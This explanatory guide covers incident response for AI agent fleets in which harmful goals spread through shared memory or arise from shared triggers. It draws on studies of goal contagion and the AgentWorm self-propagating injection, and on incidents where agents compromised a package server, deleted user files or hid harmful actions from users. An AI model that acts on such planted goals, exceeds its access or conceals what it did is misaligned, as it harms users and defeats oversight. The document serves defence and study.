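The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, such as deleting a colleague's branch or marking unsafe answers as safe, and tried them on 11 models, running each combination eight times. The harmful tools had no real effects. When the first session contained no harmful prompt, no second agent took the harmful action, so the second agents' misbehaviour was contagion by the definitions in the first section.

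The table compares the same 156 combinations of scenario and model under three conditions. The auditor was a separate AI model that read each note before it reached the memory and rejected those it judged harmful. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. They assume that a defence weakens every handover in a chain equally. The experiment did not test this, because the second agent was always the last.

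| Condition | Runs in which the goal carried over | Transmission cut | R that such a cut could bring below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71% | None | Already below 1 |
| Memory auditor | 34% | About 52% | Up to about 2 |
| Memory tool removed | 11% | About 85% | Up to about 6 |

On these figures, an auditor would stop an outbreak with R = 1.2 but not one with R = 4. Removing the memory tool would stop both, but would not prevent every case. In the 11% of runs where the goal still spread, it travelled through ordinary files that the second agent came across during its own work. That 11% is an average, and models differed widely. Gemini 3.6 Flash still passed goals on in all but one of the scenarios where it had done so with memory, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in none of its 15.

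The experiment shows that agents can pass on goals in this way, but its rates do not predict how often they would do so unprompted, because the researchers used prompts to induce the misalignment. The strongest prompts stated the goal outright and sometimes hinted that it should be carried into later sessions. Across the ten models that could be fully tested, the goal carried over in 58% of runs with these explicit prompts and in 18% when the prompt described only what the agent valued.

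Responders should use the system's configuration to list the possible paths, including less obvious ones such as ticket queues, before looking at which paths the agents have used. In the branch example, the company would also have to check the code repositories, since agents can read one another's files and the messages attached to changes.

Responders should also use technical restrictions to block the paths by which the behaviour spreads, since instructions to agents are much less effective. Matsuoka describes an experimental attack called AgentWorm, in which a message made an agent save a harmful instruction in its startup file and forward it to others. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%, while running agents in temporary environments where they couldn't alter the startup file reduced it to zero. Blocking only the harmful command stopped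 agents from doing damage themselves, but they could still infect others.

### Step 4: end or reset the agents that still hold the content

Cleaning the store does not remove the harmful entry from the context of agents that have already read it. Those agents can still act on the entry or write it down again. Responders can end each exposed agent, losing its unfinished work, or reset it by starting the same task with a fresh context.

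Restarting the software does not always remove a harmful instruction. In the AgentWorm tests the instruction survived five restarts in all 90 trials, because each restart loaded the same startup file. Long-running agents also summarise their own history to save space, and a summary can preserve harmful content. Das and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI that its models had written unauthorised instructions into such summaries. It is safer to rebuild the context from the original task than from anything the agent wrote.

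Telling an exposed agent to ignore what it read would be easier, but some evidence suggests this is unreliable. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had models play games in which three players choose between cooperating and exploiting each other, and gave the models a personality questionnaire before and after. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for Machiavellianism, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.14 after games among ordinary players and by 0.25 when one of the others had instructions to lie and do whatever it took to win. When the researchers repeated the model's system prompt before every turn, the score rose by 0.38. Meta's Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern.

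The result is weaker than it looks. Of the four models, gpt-oss-120b hardly changed, and the scores come from answers to questions rather than from actions. The system prompt also described the model as "a competitive game player", so repeating it may have encouraged the behaviour that the questionnaire measured. Reminding models of the cooperative views they had expressed before the game worked much better. Still, a reminder has to contain the right content to help, and responders may not know what that is during an incident, whereas they can do a reset without knowing it.

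An exposed agent that has done nothing wrong may still hold the harmful goal, so its good behaviour is not enough reason to spare it. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, the second agent attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs when the situation allowed it and in 32% when it did not, so many agents that held the goal did nothing until they had an opportunity. In 53% of the runs where the action succeeded, the agent did not mention it to the user. An exposed coding agent that has deleted nothing may not have met a name clash yet.

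### Step 5: restore the store from before the first harmful write

Responders should clean the store only after they have dealt with the exposed agents and the other paths, or the agents may fill it again. The store still needs cleaning if the model is changed. Das and colleagues also tested having one model write the note and another inherit it. In the scenario about a colleague's branch, the goal carried over to GPT-5.6 Sol in two of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash had written it. In another scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on a goal from the much smaller GPT-5 Mini in five of eight runs, compared with one of eight for a goal from itself. These are among the clearest of 12 such cases, so they show that goals can pass to a more capable model but don't measure how often it happens.

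There are three ways to clean a store:

| Method | What it loses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete selected entries | Only what responders judge harmful | Harmful entries that look ordinary; copies in other words |
| Restore a snapshot | Everything written since the snapshot, sound entries included | Harmful entries older than the snapshot |
| Start empty | The whole store | Nothing in the store, but also none of the reasons agents misused it |

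Deleting selected entries depends on recognising them. The auditor in the experiments by Das and colleagues is a fair test of how well an AI model does this from the text alone. Plainly harmful goals carried over in 48% of runs without the auditor and 14% with it. Goals that were wrong only in context, such as rewriting a user's email without permission, carried over in 68% of runs without it and 40% with it. Responders should do better, though it is unknown by how much, because they know which behaviour they are looking for and have the list from step 2. If the memory uses a search index built from its entries, responders also have to rebuild the index, as CoSAI advises, or traces of the deleted entries may remain in it.

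Restoring a snapshot spares responders from judging each entry, but only if they know when the first harmful write happened. That may be long before the first visible damage. Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between writing a goal into memory and testing whether the agent would act on it. The memory grew substantially in eight cases, and in five of those the goal was still nearly as effective at the end. The sessions could add notes but not delete any, which made the goal more likely to survive. Responders should therefore find the date by working back through the write log from the harmful entries, and choose a snapshot from some way before it, though an older snapshot loses more sound work.

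In one case where the goal faded, a later agent recorded a warning in the memory that the inherited instruction was malicious, and the harmful action stopped. Restoring an earlier snapshot would also delete such a warning, along with the entries it warned about. If responders keep any of the later contents, they should keep the warnings too.

Emptying a store is the surest way to clean it, but it also loses the most data. How much that matters depends on what the store is for. A package cache can be refilled from the original sources, but a memory of working tips has no other source. Emptying the store also doesn't remove the agents' reasons for misusing it. OpenAI found this in July 2026, when a new message board appeared on its rebuilt package server within three days.

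For a memory with a good log, it is probably best to restore a snapshot from before the first harmful write and then add back later entries by agents that are not on the exposure list. In the branch story, that would mean going back to Monday evening's memory and adding back the tips that unexposed agents wrote on Tuesday. This loses much less than restoring the snapshot alone, but if the exposure list misses an agent, any harmful entries that agent wrote will be added back too.

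### Step 6: keep old copies from synchronising back

Many systems copy shared data automatically, for example between offices, from a server to an agent's local machine, or from a backup to a replacement server. A copy made before the cleaning can overwrite the cleaned store hours later, which will look like a new outbreak. Responders should switch off synchronisation before restoring anything, then either clean each copy or delete it and let the system make a new one from the restored store.

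Matsuoka argues that responders must reset every place that holds lasting state, including startup files, plugins, synchronised agent profiles and project settings. He cites conventional malware from May 2026 that added itself to the settings of coding agents and editors. It ran again whenever someone opened an infected project, and it searched the disk for other projects to copy itself into. No agent passed it on, but the recovery problem is the same, because one uncleaned project could reinfect the others.

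Matsuoka points out that if the agents' login can change the backups, a restore may bring back the contaminated state or fail. Responders should restore from a copy that the agents could never write to, using a login that no agent has held.

### Step 7: restart in small groups and watch

There will be pressure to restart because agents work less well without memory. Das and colleagues think simply blocking memory or files is unlikely to be workable, since useful agents depend on them, but they did not measure the loss. The experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues gives a partial idea of it. When agents had private stores, tasks that needed another agent's result failed every time. The agents also wasted effort looking for the missing number, using 6.2 store operations each instead of 5.0 in the original version and 8.5 instead of 5.3 in the rebuilt one. An agent whose task needs nothing from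 others should lose much less. In the branch example, agents without memory would have to solve problems their colleagues had already solved, but they could still write code.

Responders can reduce this disruption by bringing the memory back in stages. Agents can first read the restored store without writing to it, which gives them back most of the old knowledge while preventing new entries from spreading. Next, each agent can get a private area for its own notes. Responders restore shared writing last, and only for a small group of agents whose channels do not reach the rest of the fleet.

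The group has to run long enough to meet the situation that caused trouble. If no coding agent meets a name clash all morning, responders learn nothing about how agents will handle one, so the company should create some clashes on purpose, using disposable branches. Responders then watch for new entries that recommend the harmful action and for agents that misbehave after reading another agent's entry. They can estimate R directly, though roughly, by counting how many further agents each misbehaving agent affects.

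One quiet group is weak evidence that R has fallen below 1, because small outbreaks often die out by luck. Suppose an outbreak starts with one misbehaving agent, and each misbehaving agent independently affects a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean R. The probability q that the outbreak dies out is then the smallest solution of q = e^(R(q − 1)). For R = 4, q is only about 2%, so an outbreak would nearly always keep spreading. For R = 1.2, q is about 69%. At that rate, it takes eight separate groups, each starting with one misbehaving agent, to bring the probability that every outbreak dies out just below 5%.

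It helps to keep another group of agents with no channel between them. If these agents also start deleting branches, they can't have learned it from one another, and cleaning the store again will not help.

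## If the agents share a trigger, when is it enough to remove it, change the prompt or roll back the model?

When agents that can't reach one another start misbehaving in the same way, they almost certainly share a cause. Removing the trigger is enough if it would have misled a careful agent too and can't return by another route. In the faulty-tool version of the branch story, agents read in an error message that a colleague's branch is abandoned and safe to delete. Deleting the branch is reasonable given that information, so the company can go back to the old release of the tool and keep the same model.

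The impossible tasks in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluations were a different kind of trigger, because a careful agent would have reported that it couldn't solve them. Removing the tasks leaves a model that may start another message board the next time it gets stuck, so responders also have to change how the agents react, through the prompt, a filter or the model itself.

### How responders find the shared part

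Responders list the agents that misbehaved and those that did not, and note each one's model version, system prompt, harness, tool versions, task and start time. A value common in one list and rare in the other may point to the trigger. The list of unaffected agents should include only those that had an opportunity to misbehave. In the branch example, those are the agents that ran into a name clash.

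Suppose 850 of the company's 1,000 agents got the new release of the tool overnight, while the other 150, which started before midnight, still run Monday's release. By noon, 400 agents have run into a name clash, and 300 of those 400 have deleted a branch.

| Compared feature | 300 agents that deleted a branch | 100 agents that met a clash and deleted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | Same for all | Same for all |
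| System prompt | Same for all | Same for all |
| Version-control tool | 300 on the new release | 40 on the new release, 60 on Monday's |
| Start time | 300 after midnight | 40 after midnight, 60 before |

Among agents that met a clash, 300 of the 340 on the new release deleted a branch, and none of the 60 on the old release did. But only agents that started after midnight got the update, so start time could explain the difference equally well. Every agent has the same model and prompt, so the comparison also can't rule out that either contributed. A more cautious model, for example, might have asked a colleague before deleting anything.

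Responders can separate these possibilities by running disposable copies of an affected agent and changing one thing at a time, for example starting a new agent with Monday's release of the tool. Removing a part to see whether the behaviour disappears is called ablation. Because of random sampling, one clean run proves little. If copies misbehave with probability p and the removed part made no difference, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Getting that below 5% takes 9 runs if p is 30% and 99 if p is 3%, or about 3/p runs when p is small.

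xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used ablation in July 2025 on Grok, its chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update began adding a set of outdated instructions to Grok's input. The bot went on to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and tested the instructions until they had identified three lines as responsible. One of these told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed hateful ones.

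A copy of xAI's full statement on a personal website, *groks instructies*, lists eleven added instructions. These can be combined in 2,048 ways, so responders in a hurry will test only some combinations and may miss instructions that do harm only together.

In the same statement, xAI said that other services running on Grok models were unaffected, and concluded that the fault was independent of the model. The comparison shows that the model alone did not cause the fault. But the lines did harm only because the model followed them when the posts were hateful, and xAI does not describe testing the same lines on a different model.

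In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the clearest suspected trigger is a task that no model had ever solved. Such a task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as one that some model had solved.

### When several faults overlap

Comparisons get much harder if more than one thing is wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

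- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- New code for choosing the next word, deployed on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates), sometimes discarded the most probable word.

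Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from normal variation. It opened an investigation in late August. Each fault produced different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms, so the reports together looked like a random decline in quality. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted rose from 0.8% at the start to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Because the change was routine, Anthropic did not immediately connect it with the complaints. Responders' list of recent changes should therefore include those nobody considers risky.

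It also helps to make a separate comparison for each symptom. The foreign characters appeared on Anthropic's own service but not on the Amazon and Google clouds that also offer Claude, which suggests the cause was in how Anthropic ran the models. Comparing by model name would not have been enough, since two agents on Sonnet 4 could get their answers from differently configured servers.

Agents are especially exposed to such faults because they make many requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, an agent making 50 requests would have a 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%, chance of at least one misrouting. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others. In a fleet, this would affect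 some agents much more than others, which is easy to mistake for harmful behaviour spreading between them.

### The remedies, from fastest to slowest

The table lists how long each remedy took, where a company has documented it. Two entries come from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

| Remedy | Documented time | Enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the task or input | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July 2026 | Responders control every route by which the trigger arrives, and it would have misled a careful agent |
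| Change the prompt or harness | OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on the day it became clear that the GPT-4o update was faulty | The fault lies in the instructions or tools |
| Filter the class of input | None in these cases | Responders can describe the class, and the fleet's work doesn't depend on it |
| Return to an earlier model | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | The behaviour arrived with the newer version |
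| Retrain the model | OpenAI gives no duration for its plans after July 2026 | A test can detect the behaviour, and the new model passes it |

Removing a shared input can be enough to fix the problem completely. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which agents traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. All the agents in a run used the same model, one of two from Anthropic or one from Google, and read the same eight pieces of commentary each round. In one condition, every piece contained the false claim that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. In runs with only agents, their orders then moved the price in the right direction only 42–68% of the time, depending on the model, and the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. With generic, mixed commentary, every order moved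 the price in the right direction. The false commentary included an instruction to use the lower estimate, so the agents were partly following instructions.

The researchers controlled the commentary, but operators often don't control the trigger. xAI couldn't withdraw hateful posts from X, and no single task or document caused the problem with GPT-4o. Where operators do control the input, how quickly they can remove it depends on whether they can select work by type. OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations across the company by task, agent or workload.

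Changing the prompt can mean removing bad instructions or adding good ones, and the two differ in how much they can be expected to fix. xAI switched off Grok's replies at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, some 16 hours after the update, and removed the added instructions once it had found the cause. It then simulated the posts and threads that had produced the bad replies to check that they no longer did. Responders can run this check only if they have kept the triggering inputs.

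OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company used a prompt change to counteract behaviour the model had learned while it rolled the model back. A GPT-4o update released on 24 and 25 April made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI intended the prompt change to "mitigate much of the negative impact" in the meantime, but it has published no measurement of how well it worked.

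An added instruction may not be enough, because the model's training and the rest of the context also affect its behaviour. xAI said a few lines of instructions were enough to make Grok ignore its core values in some situations, and a later input could override a corrective line in the same way. A new prompt may also not reach agents that are already running, since many harnesses load the system prompt only at the start of a task. Responders should restart those agents or check that they have the new text.

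Filters can fail by blocking the fleet's intended work. OpenAI's customer products have classifiers that stop dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach the model, and the company says these would have flagged ExploitGym. It ran that evaluation without them to measure the models' capabilities. A filter can also target the wrong class of tasks. No cybersecurity filter would have stopped the ordinary tasks with missing files that led to OpenAI's first message board.

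Responders can also filter what agents do. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent takes it. OpenAI ran this reviewer on transcripts from the July incident and found, in preliminary experiments, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one, but a persistent agent may need only one that the reviewer misses. The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Kim and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because the graders and those models made the same mistakes. Their test used exam questions, so it is only a reason to test a reviewer from another developer as well.

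Responders can roll back a model without knowing which change caused the harm. The GPT-4o update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The revised explanation made no difference to users, because the rollback had already removed all the changes, including any that were improvements.

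However, rolling back to an earlier version may only hide the fault. Anthropic had known since December 2024 that its code sometimes dropped the most probable word, and it had added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. Anthropic went back to the old code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the bug there. To remove the cause, it replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient, and worked with the compiler's engineers on a repair.

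If the model has learned the behaviour and every usable earlier version has it too, the remedy is retraining. OpenAI's plan after the July incident includes training signals that discourage unsafe actions, and exercises meant to make agents resist manipulation over unverified channels. The company will also set thresholds for when to contain a model at once, when to correct it during training and when to wait for the next run. As a rough guide to the normal pace, GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, or one retrained version every two to three months. An emergency fix could be faster.

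Retraining can also introduce new faults. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which came from this kind of further training, was sycophantic. It did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. Before responders rely on retraining, they need a test that the old model fails.

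### OpenAI's test of its own prompt and harness

After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. OpenAI says in one place that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. In another, it says that with Codex's harness and system prompt the tendency can drop to less than 1% of its level with the kind of short, generic prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary and does not explain whether the two statements describe the same result.

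A drop of this size would mean that changes around the model can work nearly as well as replacing it. It is much larger than the effect of written warnings against the AgentWorm attack, which cut its success rate by less than half. But OpenAI does not name the model or give the baseline rate, and "can drop" may describe the best case. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1% of a baseline b takes about 300/b runs with no compromises, which is 600 runs for a baseline of 50% and 3,000 for a baseline of 10%. OpenAI could easily run that many, but it does not report how many it ran.

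OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Responders would want to know, because a prompt is much easier to change during an incident than a harness. The result doesn't apply to companies that build agents on OpenAI's models with their own harnesses and prompts. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the agents in the test could reach one another, as the agents in July could.

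Even a hundredfold reduction in the rate of misbehaviour may not be enough for a large fleet. If 30% of 1,000 agents would misbehave, reducing that to 0.3% leaves three on average, and the chance that at least one misbehaves is about 95%. If agents can pass the behaviour on, one may be enough to spread it again.

OpenAI's own test is a good reason for the company to stop running capable models with bare prompts. It is weaker evidence that the company's products are safe, because OpenAI designed the measure and has not published the test or the data. An outside evaluator could repeat the experiment, changing the prompt and the harness separately and having several agents share a server.

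### What a rollback leaves behind

None of the three cases from 2025 involved a fleet of destructive agents. Rolling back a chatbot stops the bad answers and leaves little to repair, but agents that can act leave more damage behind. In a case described in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a single coding agent was cleaning up a test environment that contained 614 folders pointing to the user's live files. It followed these links and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that could have restored them. The fastest remedy in the table takes hours, which is too slow to prevent damage like this.

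In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens valid for a year, and one agent replaced a trusted software image in the package server's cache with an image it controlled. Anything that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the substitute, even if the research model had been withdrawn. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Responders had to rebuild the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. Damage outside the company takes longer to find. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September that its models might have affected their systems. Some agents had altered public wiki pages, which then needed cleaning up.

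Rolling back also leaves shared stores unchanged, and goals stored there can pass to a replacement model. The replacement may also share the original weakness. OpenAI believes that all current frontier models engage in reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. It also found that such cheating increased over the training runs that led to its research model. An earlier version might therefore cheat less, but it would probably still cheat sometimes.

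Switching to another company's model is not a reliable fix either. On a leaderboard of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, whoever made them. On that leaderboard, a shared company went with 6.6 points more agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy went with 1.4 points more. On a smaller leaderboard of 71 models, the figures were 2.2 points for a shared company and 5.5 for accuracy. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

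Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in decisions. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each decision that the gap between price and fair value did not explain. This part was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference. If N models have errors of variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between them, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Only the first term shrinks as N grows. With the measured values, the average error of even a very large mix of models would have about half the variance of a single model's error. The evidence is limited to 21 pairs of models and one kind of decision.

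Responders might do better to pick a replacement by how it behaves than by who made it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how much smaller their answers became when compressed together, which indicates how many patterns they share, then measured how often pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. After correcting for chance, the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers about half as much as the most similar ones, though still more than chance. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not separate the pairs this way. But the link was weak after controlling for meaning and ability, and the models tested had no tools or memory.

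None of these studies measured destructive actions by agents, but they give responders a good reason to replay the triggering inputs on the replacement model before moving the fleet to it. The replay takes little time if the responders have kept the inputs.

Finally, the old model may still be running somewhere, as the last checkpoint of OpenAI's research model family was until 29 July. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Models trained on a faulty model's output also need checking, because they may have learned the same behaviour. OpenAI now plans to test models that it uses only to train other models, and to filter generated training data that could pass on unwanted behaviour. A fix can also reach some copies later than others. Anthropic deployed its fix for the misrouted requests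 on 4 September 2025, but it did not reach Google's cloud until 16 September or Amazon's until 18 September. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, before the fix had reached Amazon's cloud.

### Who can do what

A company that rents its model can use every remedy in the table except retraining, though it can return to an earlier model only if the developer still offers one. Only the developer can withdraw a model everywhere or repair the servers it runs on. In the Grok and GPT-4o cases, xAI and OpenAI each developed and operated its own model, which helps explain how they could act within a day or two of noticing the problem.

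Customers could not have repaired any of Anthropic's three faults, but some could have avoided them. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults did not affect those platforms. A company that compared how its agents behaved on different platforms could have switched to the same model on a less affected one and kept working.

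Customers may not know that the model has changed. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it has since promised to announce even subtle changes. Sometimes a session is switched to another model automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's safety harness had moved the session to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and that this may have contributed. This is one incident with an uncertain cause, but it is a reason to log which model answered each request as well as which model the company requested.

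Developers can repair the model but often can't see the transcripts of its failures. Anthropic's privacy rules, for example, limit when its engineers can read conversations that users have not reported, so they often could not examine the failures they were trying to reproduce. A customer has its own agents' transcripts, and can give the developer much of what it needs to find the part that the affected agents share by sending a list of affected and unaffected agents, with times, platforms and a few triggering inputs.

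## What happens when the wrong diagnosis is treated, or when both are true?

A remedy for the wrong cause often seems to work for a while. Cleaning a store or changing a model usually involves restarting the agents, which then need time to encounter the trigger again. The delay can be long if the trigger is rare or slow to act. In July 2026, about 63 hours passed before agents were leaving messages on OpenAI's rebuilt package server again.

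An incident can also involve both a shared cause and spread between agents. In a third version of the branch story, the new release of the version-control tool gives a vague error message instead of a false one. Most agents that read it pick another branch name. A few delete the colleague's branch and store a tip that recommends doing so. Agents that find the tip then delete branches they would otherwise have left alone. The log of deletions looks the same whether the error message or the tip misled the agent.

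### What responders see after each response

In the table, cleaning the store means purging it, resetting the exposed agents and letting them all write again. Changing the model means moving to a version that reacts less badly to the trigger and leaving the store as it was.

| True cause | Clean the store | Change the model | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Misbehaviour stops. If responders missed a copy, it comes back, which can look like a common cause. | A lull, then a return as new agents read the old entries. Responders may think the new model has the same fault. | Misbehaviour stops. Responders may blame the old model and give it up for no reason. |
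| Common cause | A lull, then the old rate. Agents write new harmful entries, so responders may think they missed a copy. | Misbehaviour stops if the fault lay in the model. If the trigger would mislead any model, nothing changes, which can look like contagion. | The same as changing the model alone. Responders may credit the purge and repeat it next time, losing sound entries. |
| Both | A sharp fall, then a climb as agents refill the store. The fall looks like proof of contagion alone. | A partial fall, because old entries still influence new agents. Responders may think the model just needs more work. | A fall to a low rate. Responders may take the remaining cases for a failed purge. |

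The most serious mistakes happen when new evidence seems to confirm the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the faulty tool is the only cause, but the company purges the memory. Agents will keep deleting branches and storing tips about it. Responders who think the behaviour spreads through the memory will take the new tips as a sign that it is spreading again, and repeat the purge. They can avoid this by looking for deletions that agents made while the memory contained no tips.

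Changing the model can mislead in a different way when the cause is contagion. If the new model happens to ignore the tip, the deletions stop and the old model appears to have been the cause. The tip stays in the memory, and when a later model follows it, the company will probably blame that model.

Responders can avoid mistaking a temporary lull for a fix by comparing agents after the change with earlier agents that had run for the same length of time. If agents typically ran for six hours before their first deletion, an hour without deletions after a restart is almost no evidence that the fix worked.

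### How the two causes add up

Suppose μ agents an hour start misbehaving on their own, and each misbehaving agent causes an average of R others to misbehave. If the total settles at x agents an hour, μ of them started on their own and other agents caused the remaining Rx. So x = μ + Rx, which gives x = μ/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1.

This is a standard result for the Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. In *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024) review it as a model of events that temporarily make further events more likely, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. (They write λ for μ and η for R.) Matsuoka makes the same distinction for agents by treating a common software release as an outside event, which he excludes from his reproduction numbers.

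The numbers below are invented, with μ = 4 and R = 0.75 before anyone responds.

| Response | μ | R | Long-run rate (agents an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Halve the trigger, e.g. restore the old tool for half the agents | 2 | 0.75 | 8 |
| Halve the spread | 4 | 0.375 | 6.4 |
| Cut the channel completely | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Change to a model that halves both | 2 | 0.375 | 3.2 |
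| Remove the trigger completely | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Cutting the channel prevents 12 of the 16 cases an hour, or three-quarters. Removing the trigger would eventually prevent all 16, because every case that spread from another agent traces back to a triggered one. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so there is no single answer to how much of a mixed incident each cause explains. Responders can still compare the effects of particular remedies. Halving R prevents more cases than halving μ if R is above two-thirds, and fewer if it is below.

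The formula gives only the long-run rate. The time taken to reach it depends on how long one agent goes on influencing others. *Hawkes Processes* (Laub, Taimre and Pollett, 2015) covers the usual case, in which this influence fades exponentially. If the influence lasts an hour on average, the paper's equations imply that the gap between the current rate and the long-run rate shrinks with a time constant of 1/(1 − R) hours, which is four hours here.

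Halving the trigger immediately prevents 2 independent starts an hour, which lowers the rate from 16 cases an hour to 14. The rate then falls more slowly towards 8, reaching about 12.7 after one hour and about 10.2 after four. Even if responders remove the trigger completely, the rate is still about 9 cases an hour one hour later, and another 48 agents misbehave before the outbreak ends. Cutting the channel lowers the rate to 4 at once, provided agents stop acting on what they have already read. Responders who judge each remedy by its first hour will therefore tend to diagnose contagion, even in an incident that would never have begun without the trigger.

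Contagion also makes the counts vary more. In the example, 64 agents misbehave in an average four-hour period. If they had all started independently, the standard deviation would be 8. With R = 0.75 it is about 20, according to the covariance formula in the 2015 tutorial. A four-hour count of 44 would therefore be a clear sign of improvement if the agents had started independently, but an ordinary fluctuation with R = 0.75.

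If R is above 1, misbehaviour grows exponentially instead of settling at a long-run rate. With R = 1.2, μ = 4 and the same one-hour influence, it takes about 8 hours to reach 100 agents an hour. Halving the trigger from the start delays that to about 11 hours. Halving it after the rate has reached 100 has almost no effect, since only 4 of those 100 started on their own. Responders have to get R below 1 first, which can mean cutting the channel or switching to a model that is less prone to copying other agents.

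### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a fleet so large that it never runs out of agents to affect. At 16 an hour, a fleet of 1,000 would have 384 misbehaving agents after a day, and if other agents contact them as often as they contact the rest, R would fall from 0.75 to about 0.46. The rate of new cases then drops even if no remedy works, so whichever one responders tried last will seem to have worked.

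It also assumes steady conditions, but companies run more agents at some hours than at others, and triggers tend to arrive with software updates. Laub, Lee and colleagues note that μ can vary over time to allow for this, though responders would then have to estimate, during an incident, how it varies.

The assumption that starts are independent is the least realistic one, since one overnight update can set off hundreds of agents together. *A cluster representation of the renewal Hawkes process* (2023) analyses a variant that relaxes this assumption by letting the timing of each start depend on the time since the last one. The derivation of the long-run average above never used independence, so that result still holds, but estimates of R do rely on it. Responders who have only the times can't distinguish a burst of agents that all met the same trigger from a burst of agents copying one another,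 so they also need the exposure list.

Finally, the formula adds up the influence of the harmful entries in a store, assuming that each has the same effect regardless of the others. Agents may ignore a single odd tip but follow one that ten other agents have confirmed. In that case, a few harmful tips might fade away, while a few hundred might keep the behaviour going indefinitely.

Nobody appears to have measured μ and R in a working fleet. Matsuoka lists measuring spread between kinds of agents in a contained test fleet as future research. Until someone does, the formula is more useful for ranking remedies than for predicting numbers.

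### Failures that outlast their trigger

Large computer systems sometimes stay broken after the trigger has gone because the failure sustains itself. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern and gave a general framework for it. Brooker (2021), an engineer, recommends the paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

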